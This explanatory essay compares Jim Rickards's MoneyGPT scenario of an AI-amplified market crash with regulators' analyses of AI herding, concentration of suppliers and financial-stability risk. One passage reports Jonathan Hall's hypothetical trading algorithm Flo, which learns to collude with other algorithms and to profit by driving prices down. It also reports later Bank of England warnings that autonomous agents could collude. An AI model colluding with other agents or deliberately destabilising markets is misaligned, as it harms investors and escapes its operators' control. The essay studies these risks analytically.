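# Jim Rickards's MoneyGPT warnings compared with regulators' concerns about AI and financial stability

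## Rickards's crash scenario and the reasoning behind it

In *MoneyGPT*, the American financial writer Jim Rickards (2024) argues that artificial intelligence could bring down the stock market even if the software works as intended. He reasons that if enough investors rely on similar systems, and those systems are designed to sell when the market falls, their combined selling could cause a crash. Several public bodies have voiced a related worry, including the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in difficulty and monitors its members' financial systems; the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of central banks and regulators of large economies; and the Bank of England, Britain's central bank. Gary Gensler also raised it while chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock and bond markets.

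Rickards and regulators are both concerned with financial stability, the ability of the financial system to keep working through a shock instead of making it worse. The danger they see is herding, when many investors make the same trade at the same time because they copy one another or act on the same signal. Exchanges already have one defence against a sudden fall, the circuit breaker, which halts trading for a set time after prices fall by a set percentage, but Rickards expects it to fail.

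Rickards trained as a lawyer and has worked at Citibank and at the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM). When LTCM nearly collapsed in 1998, he was the principal negotiator of the rescue sponsored by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. He now edits a financial newsletter, *Strategic Intelligence*, and has recommended gold for years, including in his book *The New Case for Gold* (2016). Besides the stock market, *MoneyGPT* covers bank runs, the nature of money, the values built into AI systems and the risk of nuclear war.

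### The scenario

Most of the first chapter of *MoneyGPT* is a story, which in the Polish edition from Onepress runs from 7:00 a.m. to 6:30 p.m. on 2 December. The Dow Jones index of large American companies starts the day at 34,210. Nick Mera, who runs his family's investment office, discusses the market with Sara, an AI assistant built on a version of GPT, the kind of language model behind ChatGPT. He expects interest rates to fall, so he has Sara buy $10 million of ten-year US government notes, mostly with borrowed money.

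Two other parties in Rickards's *MoneyGPT* are waiting to act, each unaware of the other. Colonel Huang, of the Chinese army's cyberwarfare Unit 61398, plans to break into the order systems of American banks and flood the exchanges with orders to sell shares in a few giant companies, including Apple and Nvidia. He needs a day when prices are already falling, because a rising market would absorb some of his selling. In Majorca, two swindlers named Ronnie and Stefan bet $1 billion on a fall in share prices and another $1 billion on a fall in government notes. They then release a video in which the chair of the Federal Reserve, "Ray Dowell", hints at another rise in interest rates during a speech in New York. The speech took place, but it was about mortgage lending, and the remarks on rates are a deepfake, an AI-made imitation of a real person's voice and appearance. No network carried the speech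 live, so the business channels have no footage of their own to check the clip against, and they run it. The transcript that the Federal Reserve published that morning doesn't mention rates, but a CNBC reporter assumes the chair departed from the script, which makes the warning seem more urgent.

In Rickards's scenario, prices start falling at once. By eleven o'clock the Dow is down 3 percent on the day, and automated selling takes over from human judgement. Rickards describes two types of program. The older type uses stop-losses, which are standing instructions to sell part of a holding once the price has dropped by a given amount, then another part after a further drop. The newer type has learned from more than a century of market panics. Because panics resemble one another, its calculations keep producing the same result, which is to sell early.

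In the chapter, investors respond to the words of the faked speech, and the algorithms sell because prices are falling. AI that scans the news comes in only later, in the run on a bank. The journalist Michelle Makori described the scenario differently when she interviewed Rickards in February 2026, saying that trading systems respond to the words within milliseconds (The Singju Post, 2026).

Nick sells everything at 11:02, having lost about $6 million, half of it on the government notes. The $3 million loss on the notes is hard to believe, because $10 million of notes would have to fall 30 percent in price in one morning, whether or not he bought them with borrowed money. At 11:05, Huang starts selling through Morgan Stanley's hacked order system.

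At 11:45 the market is down 7 percent and the circuit breaker stops trading for fifteen minutes. The pause is meant to give people time to compare information and perhaps decide that shares have become cheap, but nobody outside the Federal Reserve doubts the video, and sell orders keep accumulating. When trading resumes at noon, they all reach the market at once. Within a minute the loss reaches 13 percent and trading stops again. During this second halt, the swindlers post a forged press release on the Federal Reserve's own website confirming the video. Trading then resumes for about three minutes. At 12:18 the Dow is at 27,368, down 20 percent, and the exchanges close for the day, by which time Ronnie and Stefan have made about $250 million.

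Then banks begin to fail. The New York Stock Exchange insists that Morgan Stanley honour the sales that came through its system. The bank refuses because it never made them, and the exchange shuts it out. The news leaks, lenders withdraw, and by evening the authorities have taken over the bank. At half past six, Nick congratulates himself on having got out in time. Sara tells him that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which guarantees American bank deposits up to $250,000, has closed his own bank. His $30 million in cash is now a claim on whatever the bank's assets may fetch. He asks whether anything is left. "Just the gold," she replies, in the passage that Makori read aloud. Rickards has long advocated gold, which is a reason to judge his account of how a crash could spread separately from the story's lesson about owning gold.

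### The argument under the story

Taken out of the narrative, the reasoning comes to four premises and a conclusion:

1. In a panic, selling everything and waiting in cash is a sensible course for any one investor.
2. Large investors increasingly rely on AI systems, and those systems are similar enough to recommend, or carry out, the same sale.
3. The systems sell faster than people can confer.
4. Hardly anyone remains whose duty or temperament is to buy while others sell.
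5. Prices therefore fall without a floor until the exchanges have to shut.

To extend his argument from one investor to all of them, Rickards cites the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that what works for one person works when everyone does it. His example, which he repeats in nearly every interview, is a sports stadium. A spectator who cannot see stands up and gets a better view. The person behind then has to stand, and so on, until the whole crowd is standing with the same view as before. In the chapter he adds the economist John Maynard Keynes's point that saving is prudent for one household, but the economy shrinks if every household cuts its spending at once.

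His own career supplies a better illustration than either, though he does not present it as one. In *Jim Rickards*, he told the podcast host James Altucher (2024) that LTCM's downfall was due to the lack of a good stop-loss. The fund held on to losing trades, and added to them, when it should have taken its losses. In *MoneyGPT*, stop-losses help drive the market down. Both judgements can be right, since a rule that would have saved one fund in 1998 does damage when thousands of funds follow it in the same hour.

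This leads to the central claim of Rickards's *MoneyGPT*, which its publisher sums up by saying that the danger lies in AI functioning "exactly as intended". In the chapter, Rickards says outright that he is not criticising the technology. He blames people who do not understand the tools, rely on them too heavily and let them trade with too much freedom. He attributes the collapse in his story to a forgery, a hacked website and an act of cyberwar, combined with what he calls resonance, the way similar AI systems amplify a fall that has already begun. The story fits his claim awkwardly, because only the resonance is AI working as intended.

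In the chapter in Onepress' edition, Rickards gives several reasons why the systems would be so alike. He says their designers learned the same factors at the same business schools and weight them by the same statistical methods. Risk managers set similar stop-loss limits, everyone receives the same news at the same moment, and the training data come from the same websites. He conceded to Altucher that there are "certainly differences" between programs but maintained that they all work about the same. He also said that financial advisers use near-identical software to produce supposedly personal plans. These claims are plausible, but he offers no comparison of actual trading systems to support them.

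Rickards also uses the word "AI" very broadly. He counts a refrigerator that signals that it needs a new water filter, and a program that alerts a trader when a share has dropped 2 percent. This definition makes it almost trivially true that AI is all over Wall Street, but it also makes it harder to say what has changed since October 1987, when automatic selling rules also fed a crash. When Altucher pressed him on this, Rickards answered that AI accelerates and amplifies an old behaviour, that people have handed decisions to it without understanding it, and that humans, who are now being taken out of the process, were the one thing that used to soften a panic.

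*The Hidden Dangers Of AI In Finance* (Sharp, 2025) quotes an article in which Rickards writes that AI systems have different trigger points but that "all will be triggered eventually as selling begets more selling". Suppose ten funds have triggers one percentage point apart, so that the first sells after a 2 percent fall and the last after an 11 percent fall. If each fund's sale pushes the market down by another percentage point, a 2 percent fall triggers the first fund, whose sale triggers the second, and so on until all ten have sold and the market is down 12 percent. If each sale moves the market by only half a point, the first fund's sale takes the fall to 2.5 percent and no other fund sells. Rickards's claim that all will eventually be triggered is therefore too strong. Whether the selling spreads depends on how far each sale moves the price compared with the distance to the next trigger,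 and the size of that move depends on how many buyers there are.

Rickards's scenario depends mostly on a lack of buyers. He recalls the specialists of the New York Stock Exchange, now gone, who were floor traders with the exclusive right to make a market in a given share and, in return, the duty to buy when everyone else was selling. Index funds, which hold whatever is in an index and must sell when their investors withdraw, have displaced many of the managers who once looked for bargains after prices fell. Rickards says in the article Sharp quotes that "there are no contrarians among the robots", and he doubts that anyone can program the instinct to buy in a slump.

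Rickards's own past counts against that last doubt. Altucher reminded him that LTCM was a computer-driven fund that bought what had fallen too far, and Rickards largely agreed. LTCM failed because prices kept moving against it until its capital of about $4 billion was no longer enough. A contrarian program can evidently be written, but keeping it solvent through a panic is hard, as it is for human contrarians. Rickards's story also includes buyers, since somebody buys what Huang sells and ends the day holding large companies at low prices, waiting for a rebound. The premise is more plausible in a weaker form, in which buyers exist but have too little money or nerve to absorb the selling at anything near the old price.

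Rickards contrasts the speed of such a crash with the panic of 1907, when the banker J. P. Morgan locked New York's leading financiers in his library overnight until they had a rescue plan. An all-night meeting is no use against a fall that takes two hours. Speed matters even more when investors trade on borrowed money. In another Rickards example, a trader puts up $200,000 to control $10 million of government notes, and a 2 percent fall in price wipes out the whole stake. People in that position hesitate and make excuses for their losses, which slows the selling, whereas an AI system closes the position at the first sign of trouble.

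Rickards reaches his conclusion without naming Gensler or any official report in the chapter's text. His argument reads like a practitioner's, drawn from market lore and his own experience.

### Bank runs

A bank run happens when many customers withdraw their deposits at the same time because they fear the bank will fail. As in the stock market panic, getting out first is wise for each depositor, but the bank cannot survive if they all try. *MoneyGPT* has a separate chapter on banking, and the publisher's summary describes runs "at lightning speed".

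The opening chapter follows only one run in detail, a run on Morgan Stanley by other institutions. Once news of the bank's exclusion from the exchange leaks, trading partners declare it in default, short-term lenders decline to renew their loans, banks cancel credit lines and clients try to move their accounts. AI systems watch the news and check it against thousands of signed contracts to see which clauses allow an exit. This takes minutes, where it once kept teams of junior lawyers up all night. This is perhaps the most original idea in the chapter. Slow paperwork used to give a troubled bank some time, and software that reads contracts quickly takes that time away, even if it never places a trade.

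Rickards cited the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender, in March 2023 as a real case. He told the business writer Bernard Marr (2024), in *AI And The Global Economy*, that the collapse "happened in two days", and suggested that AI could make the next one even faster. *Containing Technology-Driven Bank Runs*, an article for the IMF by Krogstrup, Sangill and von Sicard (2024), also calls the pace of that spring's withdrawals unprecedented and holds that digital technology accelerated them. However, it is referring to social media and mobile banking, where people still decided to withdraw their money and used their phones to do it. Silicon Valley Bank is evidence that a run can outpace the authorities, but the idea that AI systems would make the decision to withdraw is Rickards's extrapolation.

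### Possible, and how likely?

In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Rickards said that his book is nonfiction but that anyone making a forecast is "almost by definition" writing fiction, because the events have not happened. Such a scenario can still show that the steps fit together, that each actor has a motive and a means, and that a safeguard which looks sound on paper, such as a fifteen-minute halt, can fail for an unexpected reason. He insists that every technology in the story already exists, and deepfakes of public figures are in circulation.

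Rickards's scenario cannot show how probable a crash is, and its vivid detail can mislead. For the day to go as written, the Federal Reserve's chair must give a speech that no network shows live and then stay out of reach while the market collapses, and a foreign army must have an attack ready for that same morning. Each added condition makes the story feel more real but less likely to happen as told. Rickards could fairly reply that the details are interchangeable. The trouble could begin in currencies, or in London; the attackers could be Iranian; a hedge fund could fail instead of a bank. The risk would then depend on how often any shock hits a market in which automated sellers far outweigh willing buyers, and he gives no figure for that. He nonetheless ends the chapter by warning of the day "when the meltdown comes, as it certainly will". His stated grounds support a weaker claim. Financial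 panics recur, every seven or eight years by his reckoning, so another is very likely, but whether AI will turn it into a collapse with no limit is still in dispute.

The *Financial Times* and the personal-finance author Robert Kiyosaki both endorsed the book, but neither quantified the risk. In lines quoted in the publisher's publicity, the *Financial Times* found the argument about AI working as intended convincing and saw in it a case for "better guardrails". Kiyosaki urged readers to buy the book and announced a study group that Rickards had agreed to join.

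Rickards does not expect AI to surpass people. In the February 2026 interview, he said the book's conclusion explains why neither superintelligence nor artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) will arrive. His main reason, as he told Altucher in 2024, is that computers can deduce and can generalise from many cases, but nobody has managed to program common sense, which he equates with making an inspired guess from little evidence. His crash argument does not depend on AI reaching that level, since a simple stop-loss rule is enough to start a cascade.

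By then, Rickards thought a global monetary crisis was "perhaps more likely and perhaps coming sooner" than an AI crash. He told Makori this was because commercial banks, which create most of the money that people and businesses use, were cutting back and leaving the world short of dollars. In the worst case he could imagine, banks would start to fail for that reason and AI would then amplify the collapse.

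## Why Gensler, the IMF, the FSB and the Bank of England also fear herding

Gary Gensler wrote about how AI could cause a financial crisis four years before *MoneyGPT* came out. Rickards starts from what people do in a panic, while Gensler, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) before he chaired the SEC, started from the economics of the AI industry. Most of what the IMF, the FSB and the Bank of England have written about herding is closer to Gensler's argument.

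### Few suppliers, one signal

Gensler and Bailey (2020), in *Deep Learning and Financial Stability*, considered what would happen if most of the financial sector adopted deep learning, a form of AI that finds patterns in large amounts of data through many layers of simple calculations. They expected firms to become more alike and more dependent on one another, and regulation to fall behind. Vereckey, in *This 2020 paper details SEC chair's concerns about AI and finance*, describes the five pathways they saw from there to a fragile system:

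1. Many firms train their models on the same few datasets, and the models produce "highly correlated predictions that proceed in lockstep".
2. The design of the models makes rare, extreme events more likely and may lead them to the same strategies. Gensler and Bailey recalled the years before 2008, when the industry leaned on three credit-rating agencies to judge bundles of debt.
3. Models at different firms start to communicate with one another, and regulators notice only afterwards.
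4. Banks and brokers give their customers similar chatbots, whose similar advice moves money into or out of a whole class of assets at once.
5. Existing rules don't fit the new methods, and business drifts towards lightly regulated start-ups, which adopt them fastest.

Four of the five can end in herding, and the gap in regulation would let it build up unseen.

Three years later, as chair of the SEC, Gensler (2023) explained why he expected so few models to survive in *Isaac Newton to AI*, a speech to the National Press Club. AI needs huge amounts of data and computing power, which favours companies that are already large. Other businesses build their products on top of a large company's "base model". When customers use those products, they generate more data that improve the base model, and its rivals fall further behind. Financial firms that rely on the winner, or on the same supplier of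 data, then get the same signal and make similar decisions. Gensler calls such a sector a monoculture, after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which a single disease can wipe out.

He also thought supervisors could check every firm's models and still miss the problem, because their guidance deals with risks to one firm at a time. In the SEC's *Remarks before the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2023), he told his fellow regulators that each agency oversees particular firms or activities, but dependence on one AI model could extend across all of them. This is the fallacy of composition again, since buying the best model on the market is sensible for any one bank but can be risky when many banks do it.

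In *On AI in Finance*, a May 2026 interview for the EconoFact podcast, Gensler (2026) illustrated the point with the film *Her*, whose hero falls in love with an AI assistant and then learns that it is also talking to 8,316 other people. Gensler expects the United States and China each to end up with one or two dominant language models. Thousands of banks and insurers may then all follow the same model, and they could all lose it at once if it goes offline. The second risk comes from provider concentration, the dependence of many financial firms on a few suppliers, and an outage would do harm even if nobody traded on the model's advice. He guessed that a crisis centered on such a model might come in the 2030s. While still at the SEC, as Vereckey notes, he had spoken of "the crisis of 2032 or 2028".

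The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that firms using the same model will make the same trade. Two funds can put the same question to the same language model and act differently, because one holds shares for a day and the other for ten years, or because each adds its own data. Gensler also told EconoFact that 80 or 90 percent of the AI in finance is still the pattern-finding kind that firms were using between 2015 and 2020. A dominant language model therefore probably drives few trades for now, and shared data seems more likely to give firms the same signal. Gensler agreed when his interviewer, Michael Klein, suggested that several models drawing on the same data might reach similar results.

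### How the official bodies put it

The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 listed four kinds of risk from AI in capital markets. The first was faster, more volatile trading under stress, especially if AI models all respond to a shock in a similar way or shut down because of an unforeseen event. Shutdowns deserve as much attention as selling, because a program that has stopped trading isn't buying either. IMF staff described their evidence for the four risks as indicative and expected the bigger changes only in the medium to long term.

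The FSB published its own report a month later. The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the FSB's secretariat, summarised it in *Financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2025). The summary lists "market correlations", which could arise from widespread use of similar AI models and training data. Gensler made nearly the same argument.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) gives a fuller account. It sets out the views of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches for threats to the British financial system as a whole. The committee feared that AI-driven investors would hold increasingly similar positions. If they have borrowed to buy them, a fall in prices may force some to sell, which lowers prices further and forces others to sell. This can happen even if each firm has managed its own risk well, partly because no firm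 has the information or the incentive to allow for the combined effect of everyone's selling. Rickards makes the same point with his sports stadium analogy.

The FPC said the similarity might arise because firms use the same few models, use the same data, or converge on similar designs. Convergence needs no common supplier, and it is the closest the committee came to Rickards's picture of designers who all went to the same business schools. The committee also noted that open-source models could keep a few suppliers from dominating. But an error in a popular open-source component would appear in many firms at once, so open source may weaken one cause of herding while strengthening another.

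By 2026 the Bank was more concerned with AI agents, systems that can decide and act, for example by placing trades, without a person approving each step. The FPC wrote in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published that November, that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control individual agents and groups of interacting agents. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee also warned that agents in different institutions responding to similar information could speed up movements of deposits and investments and leave banks and regulators less time to react, even if every agent did what its owner intended.

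Two years earlier, Rickards had made the same claim about AI working as intended. The passage on deposits also gives some official support to his idea that AI systems could take part in a bank run, though the committee presents this as a possibility rather than something it has observed. It still considers the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited.

Expectations about human control of AI have changed quickly. Most of the firms that IMF staff consulted in 2024 considered a "human in the loop" essential to any AI-based strategy. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said it was probably unrealistic to rely on a person for every action an AI agent takes (teiss, *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*). She has also expressed concern that trading agents could amplify volatility if they react in unison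 (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*).

### Shared suppliers and shared strategies

If every fund built its own model from its own data, that would remove most of the danger Gensler describes but not the one Rickards describes. Each fund's designers could still independently conclude that it is wise to sell early in a panic.

The herding Rickards describes can happen without AI. In its November report, the Bank described hedge funds that use similar strategies and a good deal of borrowed money to trade several countries' government bonds. Its market intelligence suggested that funds cutting back these positions helped push up French borrowing costs. The effect on other countries' bonds was limited, so funds with similar strategies can sell together without causing the collapse in Rickards's story.

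A variation on the earlier example of ten funds shows the difference between the two kinds of herding. Ten funds hold the same shares, bad news knocks 5 percent off the price, and each fund that sells takes off 1 more percentage point. If all ten use one model that sells after a 5 percent fall, they all sell and the total fall is 15 percent. If their triggers instead range from 5 percent to 32 percent in steps of 3 percentage points, only the first fund sells, because its sale takes the total fall to 6 percent and the next trigger is 8 percent.

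When there are fewer buyers, each sale moves the price further. If each sale lowers the price by 3 points, the first fund's sale deepens the fall from 5 to 8 percent. Each sale then triggers the next, until the price is down 35 percent, the same fall that ten identical funds would have caused.

| Each sale lowers the price by | All ten funds sell at a 5% fall | Triggers run from 5% to 32% |
|---|---|---|
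| 1 point | 15% | 6% |
| 2.5 points | 30% | 7.5% |
| 3 points | 35% | 35% |

Variety therefore helps only while there are enough buyers, and its protection disappears abruptly. When each sale lowers the market by 3 points instead of 2.5, the total fall in the varied market jumps from 7.5 to 35 percent. Modest buying that prevented that half-point increase would reduce the total fall by 27.5 points in the varied market but only 5 in the uniform one. The column of identical triggers represents Gensler's monoculture, which does worse than the varied market whenever variety would have stopped the chain. Rickards's claim that every trigger will eventually go off holds for the varied market only in the bottom row.

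### Whether anyone would buy

Rickards expects hardly anyone to buy, but investors can profit by buying a share for less than it is worth. In his University of Exeter speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Jonathan Hall (2024), a former trader and outside member of the FPC, imagined an AI system called Val that would do this. Val is a neural network, a program that learns from examples. It estimates what an asset is worth, buys below that value and sells above it, which would steady prices on an ordinary day.

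Hall doubted that Val would be as helpful on a bad day for markets. It would need built-in limits on its losses, so if a price kept falling, it could switch from buying to selling. Success would also make Val less reliable, because investors would move their money to whatever performed best, human rivals would lose their funding, and more and more money would follow one method. Funds would then have to borrow more to keep up their returns. Hall had seen this happen in the mid-1990s, when LTCM was thriving and banks and funds were hiring mathematicians. He compared Val's world with that period, which ended in the LTCM rescue that Rickards helped to negotiate.

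Hall also worried that neural networks can fail in odd ways. Researchers once altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly, and a network identified the animal, with great confidence, as a gibbon. Hall wondered whether a tiny movement in prices could flip a trading model from "buy" to "strong sell". Such a flip would be a malfunction, so it supports general fears about AI in markets but not Rickards's thesis, which is about AI that works properly.

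Hall said that herding "is not guaranteed". Models that used different data and aimed at different time horizons might be as varied as human traders. He thought it quite possible that AI would make markets more diverse at first, but his intuition was that the variety would shrink later. He reasoned that human traders differ partly because none of them can take in everything. Once models could read all the relevant data and designers had agreed on the best method, nobody would have a reason to pay for a different one.

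Still, the reward for being different never quite disappears, because a model that buys when all the others are selling could make a fortune. But its investors might have to tolerate lower returns than Val's for years before the crash, and LTCM's failure suggests that they would also have to accept large losses during it. Stop-losses make the problem harder. Hall wanted tightly monitored limits on every trading algorithm, but in the same speech he named similar stop-loss practices as a cause of correlated selling. Rickards's remarks also treat stop-losses as both a safeguard and a cause of such selling.

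Hall's other invented algorithm, Flo, analyses traders' behaviour instead of companies. If Flo predicts more selling, it sells even a share that is already cheap, because the price is likely to fall further. Contrarians therefore profit from a falling price only if they don't buy too soon. Flo could also learn to collude with similar algorithms without anyone telling it to, because cooperation is profitable when the same traders meet repeatedly. In the worst case, it might learn that turmoil is profitable and help drive prices down. This goes beyond herding, since Flo would be exploiting the herd, and the only similar behaviour in Rickards's scenario is that of the human swindlers. The FPC included the idea in its April 2025 paper as a possible future behaviour of more autonomous models.

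In October 2025 Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at present (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026 he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the provision of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Liquidity is the ease with which people can buy or sell without moving the price much. In the ten-fund example, it determines how many points the market falls with each sale.

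Officials also see benefits that Rickards mostly passes over. AI can help prices reflect news sooner, and Gensler thinks data analytics has already made financial services cheaper for ordinary Americans. The IMF thought AI might reduce the risk to financial stability by deepening liquidity, improving risk management and helping regulators monitor markets. The FPC thought better use of data could leave fewer indebted funds exposed when prices move. It also cited an FSB suggestion that investment managers could use AI to offer more customised portfolios, which would make their clients' trades less alike. In the example of the ten funds, customised portfolios would spread out the triggers, and deeper liquidity would make each sale cost less. But the liquidity might not last through a shock, since the IMF itself was concerned that models might shut down in one.

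### Faked news

In July 2023 Gensler's communications director asked him whether he had resigned, because a false rumour that he had was spreading online, apparently from AI-generated text on a website. In his speech that month, he warned that people might use AI to influence the capital markets. In 2026 he gave the example of a foreign state posting a false story about President Trump that moves the stock market for "six or ten seconds" until the White House denies it.

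In Rickards's scenario, by contrast, nobody denies the faked speech for a whole morning. The FSB's view, as summarized by the BIS, is closer to his because it includes disinformation campaigns that could trigger bank runs or flash crashes, in which prices plunge within minutes. The IMF counted social media disinformation among the risks of market manipulation. The FPC's April 2025 paper mentioned deepfakes mainly as a way to defraud bank staff and customers, or to worsen tensions between countries.

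A quick denial helps less if funds sell even faster. Ten identical funds could all sell within Gensler's ten seconds, and the denial would then remove the original 5 percent shock but not the 10 points that their own sales had added. Contrarians would have a very good reason to buy once everyone knew the news was false, so prices would probably recover. But investors who had traded on borrowed money might already have been forced to sell at the bottom.

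### Where herding ranks

Herding is only one item on each official list. The FSB lists dependence on a few suppliers first, then market correlations, cyberattack, and poor models, data and governance, and it puts fraud and disinformation under other factors. In April 2025 the Bank of England's FPC named four areas of focus: lending and insurance decisions, financial markets (which includes herding), AI service providers, and cyberattack. These lists are not necessarily in order of importance, and the IMF put correlated trading first.

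In 2026 officials put more emphasis on other dangers. The Bank of England's July report drew attention to a possible bubble in share prices, weaknesses in cybersecurity and the increasingly opaque debts of AI companies, according to Taaffe-Maguire's *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence* (2026). Borrowing to invest in shares had also risen significantly, as Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes. In August Andrew Bailey, who chairs the FSB, wrote to the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors. His most immediate concern was the effect of the most advanced AI on cyber risk, according to the FSB's press release (2026). Bailey is also governor of the Bank of England, so the agreement between the two institutions carries less weight.

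The Bank's November report put even more weight on the financing of the AI boom. The Bank expected the largest technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of all bonds from financially sound companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Gensler also spent part of his May interview on whether the boom is a bubble. This danger differs from AI herding because it comes from what investors own rather than how they trade. A fall in AI shares could still lead to herding if everyone who had borrowed to buy them had to sell, but that could happen in a market without AI traders.

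Cyber risk, the officials' most immediate concern, is closer to *MoneyGPT*, but it resembles Colonel Huang's break-in at Morgan Stanley more than the chain of automatic selling. According to teiss, the Bank was undecided in July about whether better AI helps attackers or defenders more.

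## What surveys and experiments show about AI traders herding

AI could cause the crash that Rickards describes only if it controlled a large share of trading and the AI systems sold together. Rickards treats the first condition as already met, saying that people have handed their decisions to AI. Surveys of financial firms support him on simple automation but not, so far, on the newest AI. Researchers have begun to test whether AI traders follow one another, and in the most thorough experiment, AI traders did so less than people did.

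### How much trading AI decides

What the evidence shows about herding depends largely on which software counts as AI. Rickards uses the term for at least four kinds: programs that handle orders by fixed rules, such as a stop-loss; machine learning, which makes forecasts from patterns in past data; language models; and AI agents.

The IMF's 2024 report put algorithmic trading at about 70 percent of trading in American shares and more than half of trading in futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. These figures measure how orders reach the market, so they include trades that people decided on. If a fund manager chooses to sell a million shares and uses a program to split the sale into small pieces, every piece counts as algorithmic.

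Machine learning is common too. Trading firms told the Dutch markets regulator that 80 to 100 percent of their algorithms on the Euronext exchange use it in some way. The IMF cautions that it may only supply a signal. A separate Dutch survey, of energy traders, suggested that the algorithms with the most freedom to act may still rely on simpler methods. Gensler's estimate that most AI in finance is still the older pattern-finding kind is consistent with this, but he gave no source, and his estimate covered lending and insurance as well as trading.

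The best evidence on newer AI comes from the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), in which the FPC found "little evidence" that firms were using advanced AI (complex deep learning, language models and agents) in core trading and investment. Firms had judged that systems they could neither explain nor predict were not worth the risk in their most important work. The committee warned that better technology could change that judgement and that adoption might then accelerate significantly, so the finding could go out of date quickly.

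Seven months later the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, published a new survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 completed the detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80 percent of those 105 already had AI agents and another 14 percent planned to introduce them within a year. Most agents help people to decide. At 46 percent of the firms, agents could carry out actions within set rules, and at 22 percent they needed a person's approval for some actions. Only 2 percent had agents that could start and finish an action with little human involvement, and no more than 9 percent had agents executing trades or expected to within a year.

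Two percent of 105 firms is about two firms. The survey counts firms, not money, so a few large traders could matter more than the percentage suggests. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* also reported a figure of 2 percent from the 2024 edition, but that was the share of AI uses that involved fully autonomous decisions. Comparing the two figures would wrongly suggest that nothing had changed in two years.

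Firms have become more dependent on outside suppliers. According to DIGIT, outside companies provided 53 percent of the systems that firms rated highly material in 2026, up from 35 percent in 2024, and three providers accounted for 79 percent of the cloud and computing relationships that firms reported. These figures support Gensler's warning about an outage better than his warning about herding, because two banks that rent computing power from the same company can still run different models on it.

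JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater also do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report. A firm with such a rule can still send most of its orders through algorithms.

### Funds that AI runs

The IMF also looked at exchange-traded funds (funds that investors buy and sell like shares) in which AI picks the holdings. In 2024 these funds managed less than $1 billion in total, far too little to move the American stock market, but they give some idea of how AI trades with real money. They replaced their holdings much more often than other funds, and three of them traded more during the market turmoil of March 2020. IMF staff took this as some evidence that AI trading is procyclical, meaning it tends to push prices further in the direction they are already moving.

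That evidence is thin. Turnover counts purchases as well as sales, so a fund that bought heavily while prices fell would look the same as one that sold. The IMF chapter also cites Chen and Ren (2022), who found that AI-powered mutual funds traded less than human-managed ones. Whether AI funds trade more than people do seems to depend on the funds studied.

Patent applications are a guide to what firms may do next, though a firm may never use what it patents. The IMF found that filings on algorithmic trading and asset management increasingly mention AI. The trend is less clear among the largest American banks. They filed more than 1,400 AI-related applications in ten years, but AI's share of all their applications levelled off in the last three of those years, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial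 Sector* (2025). Job advertisements are also inconclusive. The share of American advertisements for traders, portfolio managers and similar staff that mentioned AI skills rose from 4.5 percent in 2019 to a peak of 6.6 percent in 2022, then fell to 4.9 percent in 2023.

IMF staff compared how the S&P 500 index of large American companies moved after the Federal Reserve released its meeting minutes in the periods before and after 2017, when researchers published the design behind today's language models. In the later period, the move in the first 45 seconds better predicted where the index would stand after 15 minutes. Markets seem to react to long documents faster than they did, though each period contained only 15 usable releases. Language models may not be the reason, since the later period begins years before ChatGPT.

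The IMF's stronger evidence about stress concerns ordinary algorithms. High-frequency traders constantly cancel and replace their orders, but cancellations drop sharply when investors expect large price swings, which suggests that these traders withdraw. Limits built into their programs can require them to do so. This supports Rickards's worry about missing buyers, though the withdrawal doesn't depend on AI. The record is better in calmer conditions. Sudden jumps in the prices of individual shares became rarer between 2007 and 2024, and algorithmic trading may have helped.

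### What the authorities cannot measure

In early 2025 the FSB asked its members how they monitor AI in finance and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. A large majority collected data on the use of AI, but only a few looked for signs that it was making markets move together. Some of these asked firms to rank herding against other risks, which measures how worried firms are, not how they trade. Fewer than half of the authorities collected data every year, and none did so more often.

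Another difficulty is that firms classify adapted models differently. The Financial Stability Board found that some firms report a model they bought and adapted as a supplier's, while others report it as their own. A regulator looking for Gensler's monoculture could therefore count ten in-house models and miss that all ten started from the same base.

The firms that answer voluntary surveys are also unrepresentative, and a fund whose profits depend on AI has good reason to say little about it. The biggest gap in survey coverage may be hedge funds and other non-bank investors. They face fewer constraints on adopting AI than banks do, according to the IMF, and surveys of regulated firms miss many of them.

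Regulators can track some herding closely. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026, hedge funds abandoned positions that many of them shared. The Bank of England reported that they cut their net borrowing against British government bonds by £19 billion, or 21 percent, but it has no comparable measure of how many of those decisions came from AI.

### Testing language models for herding

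Experiments are the main source of evidence on whether AI traders herd, because there is so little data from real markets. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated an experiment that the economists Cipriani and Guarino had run on 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the professionals with language models.

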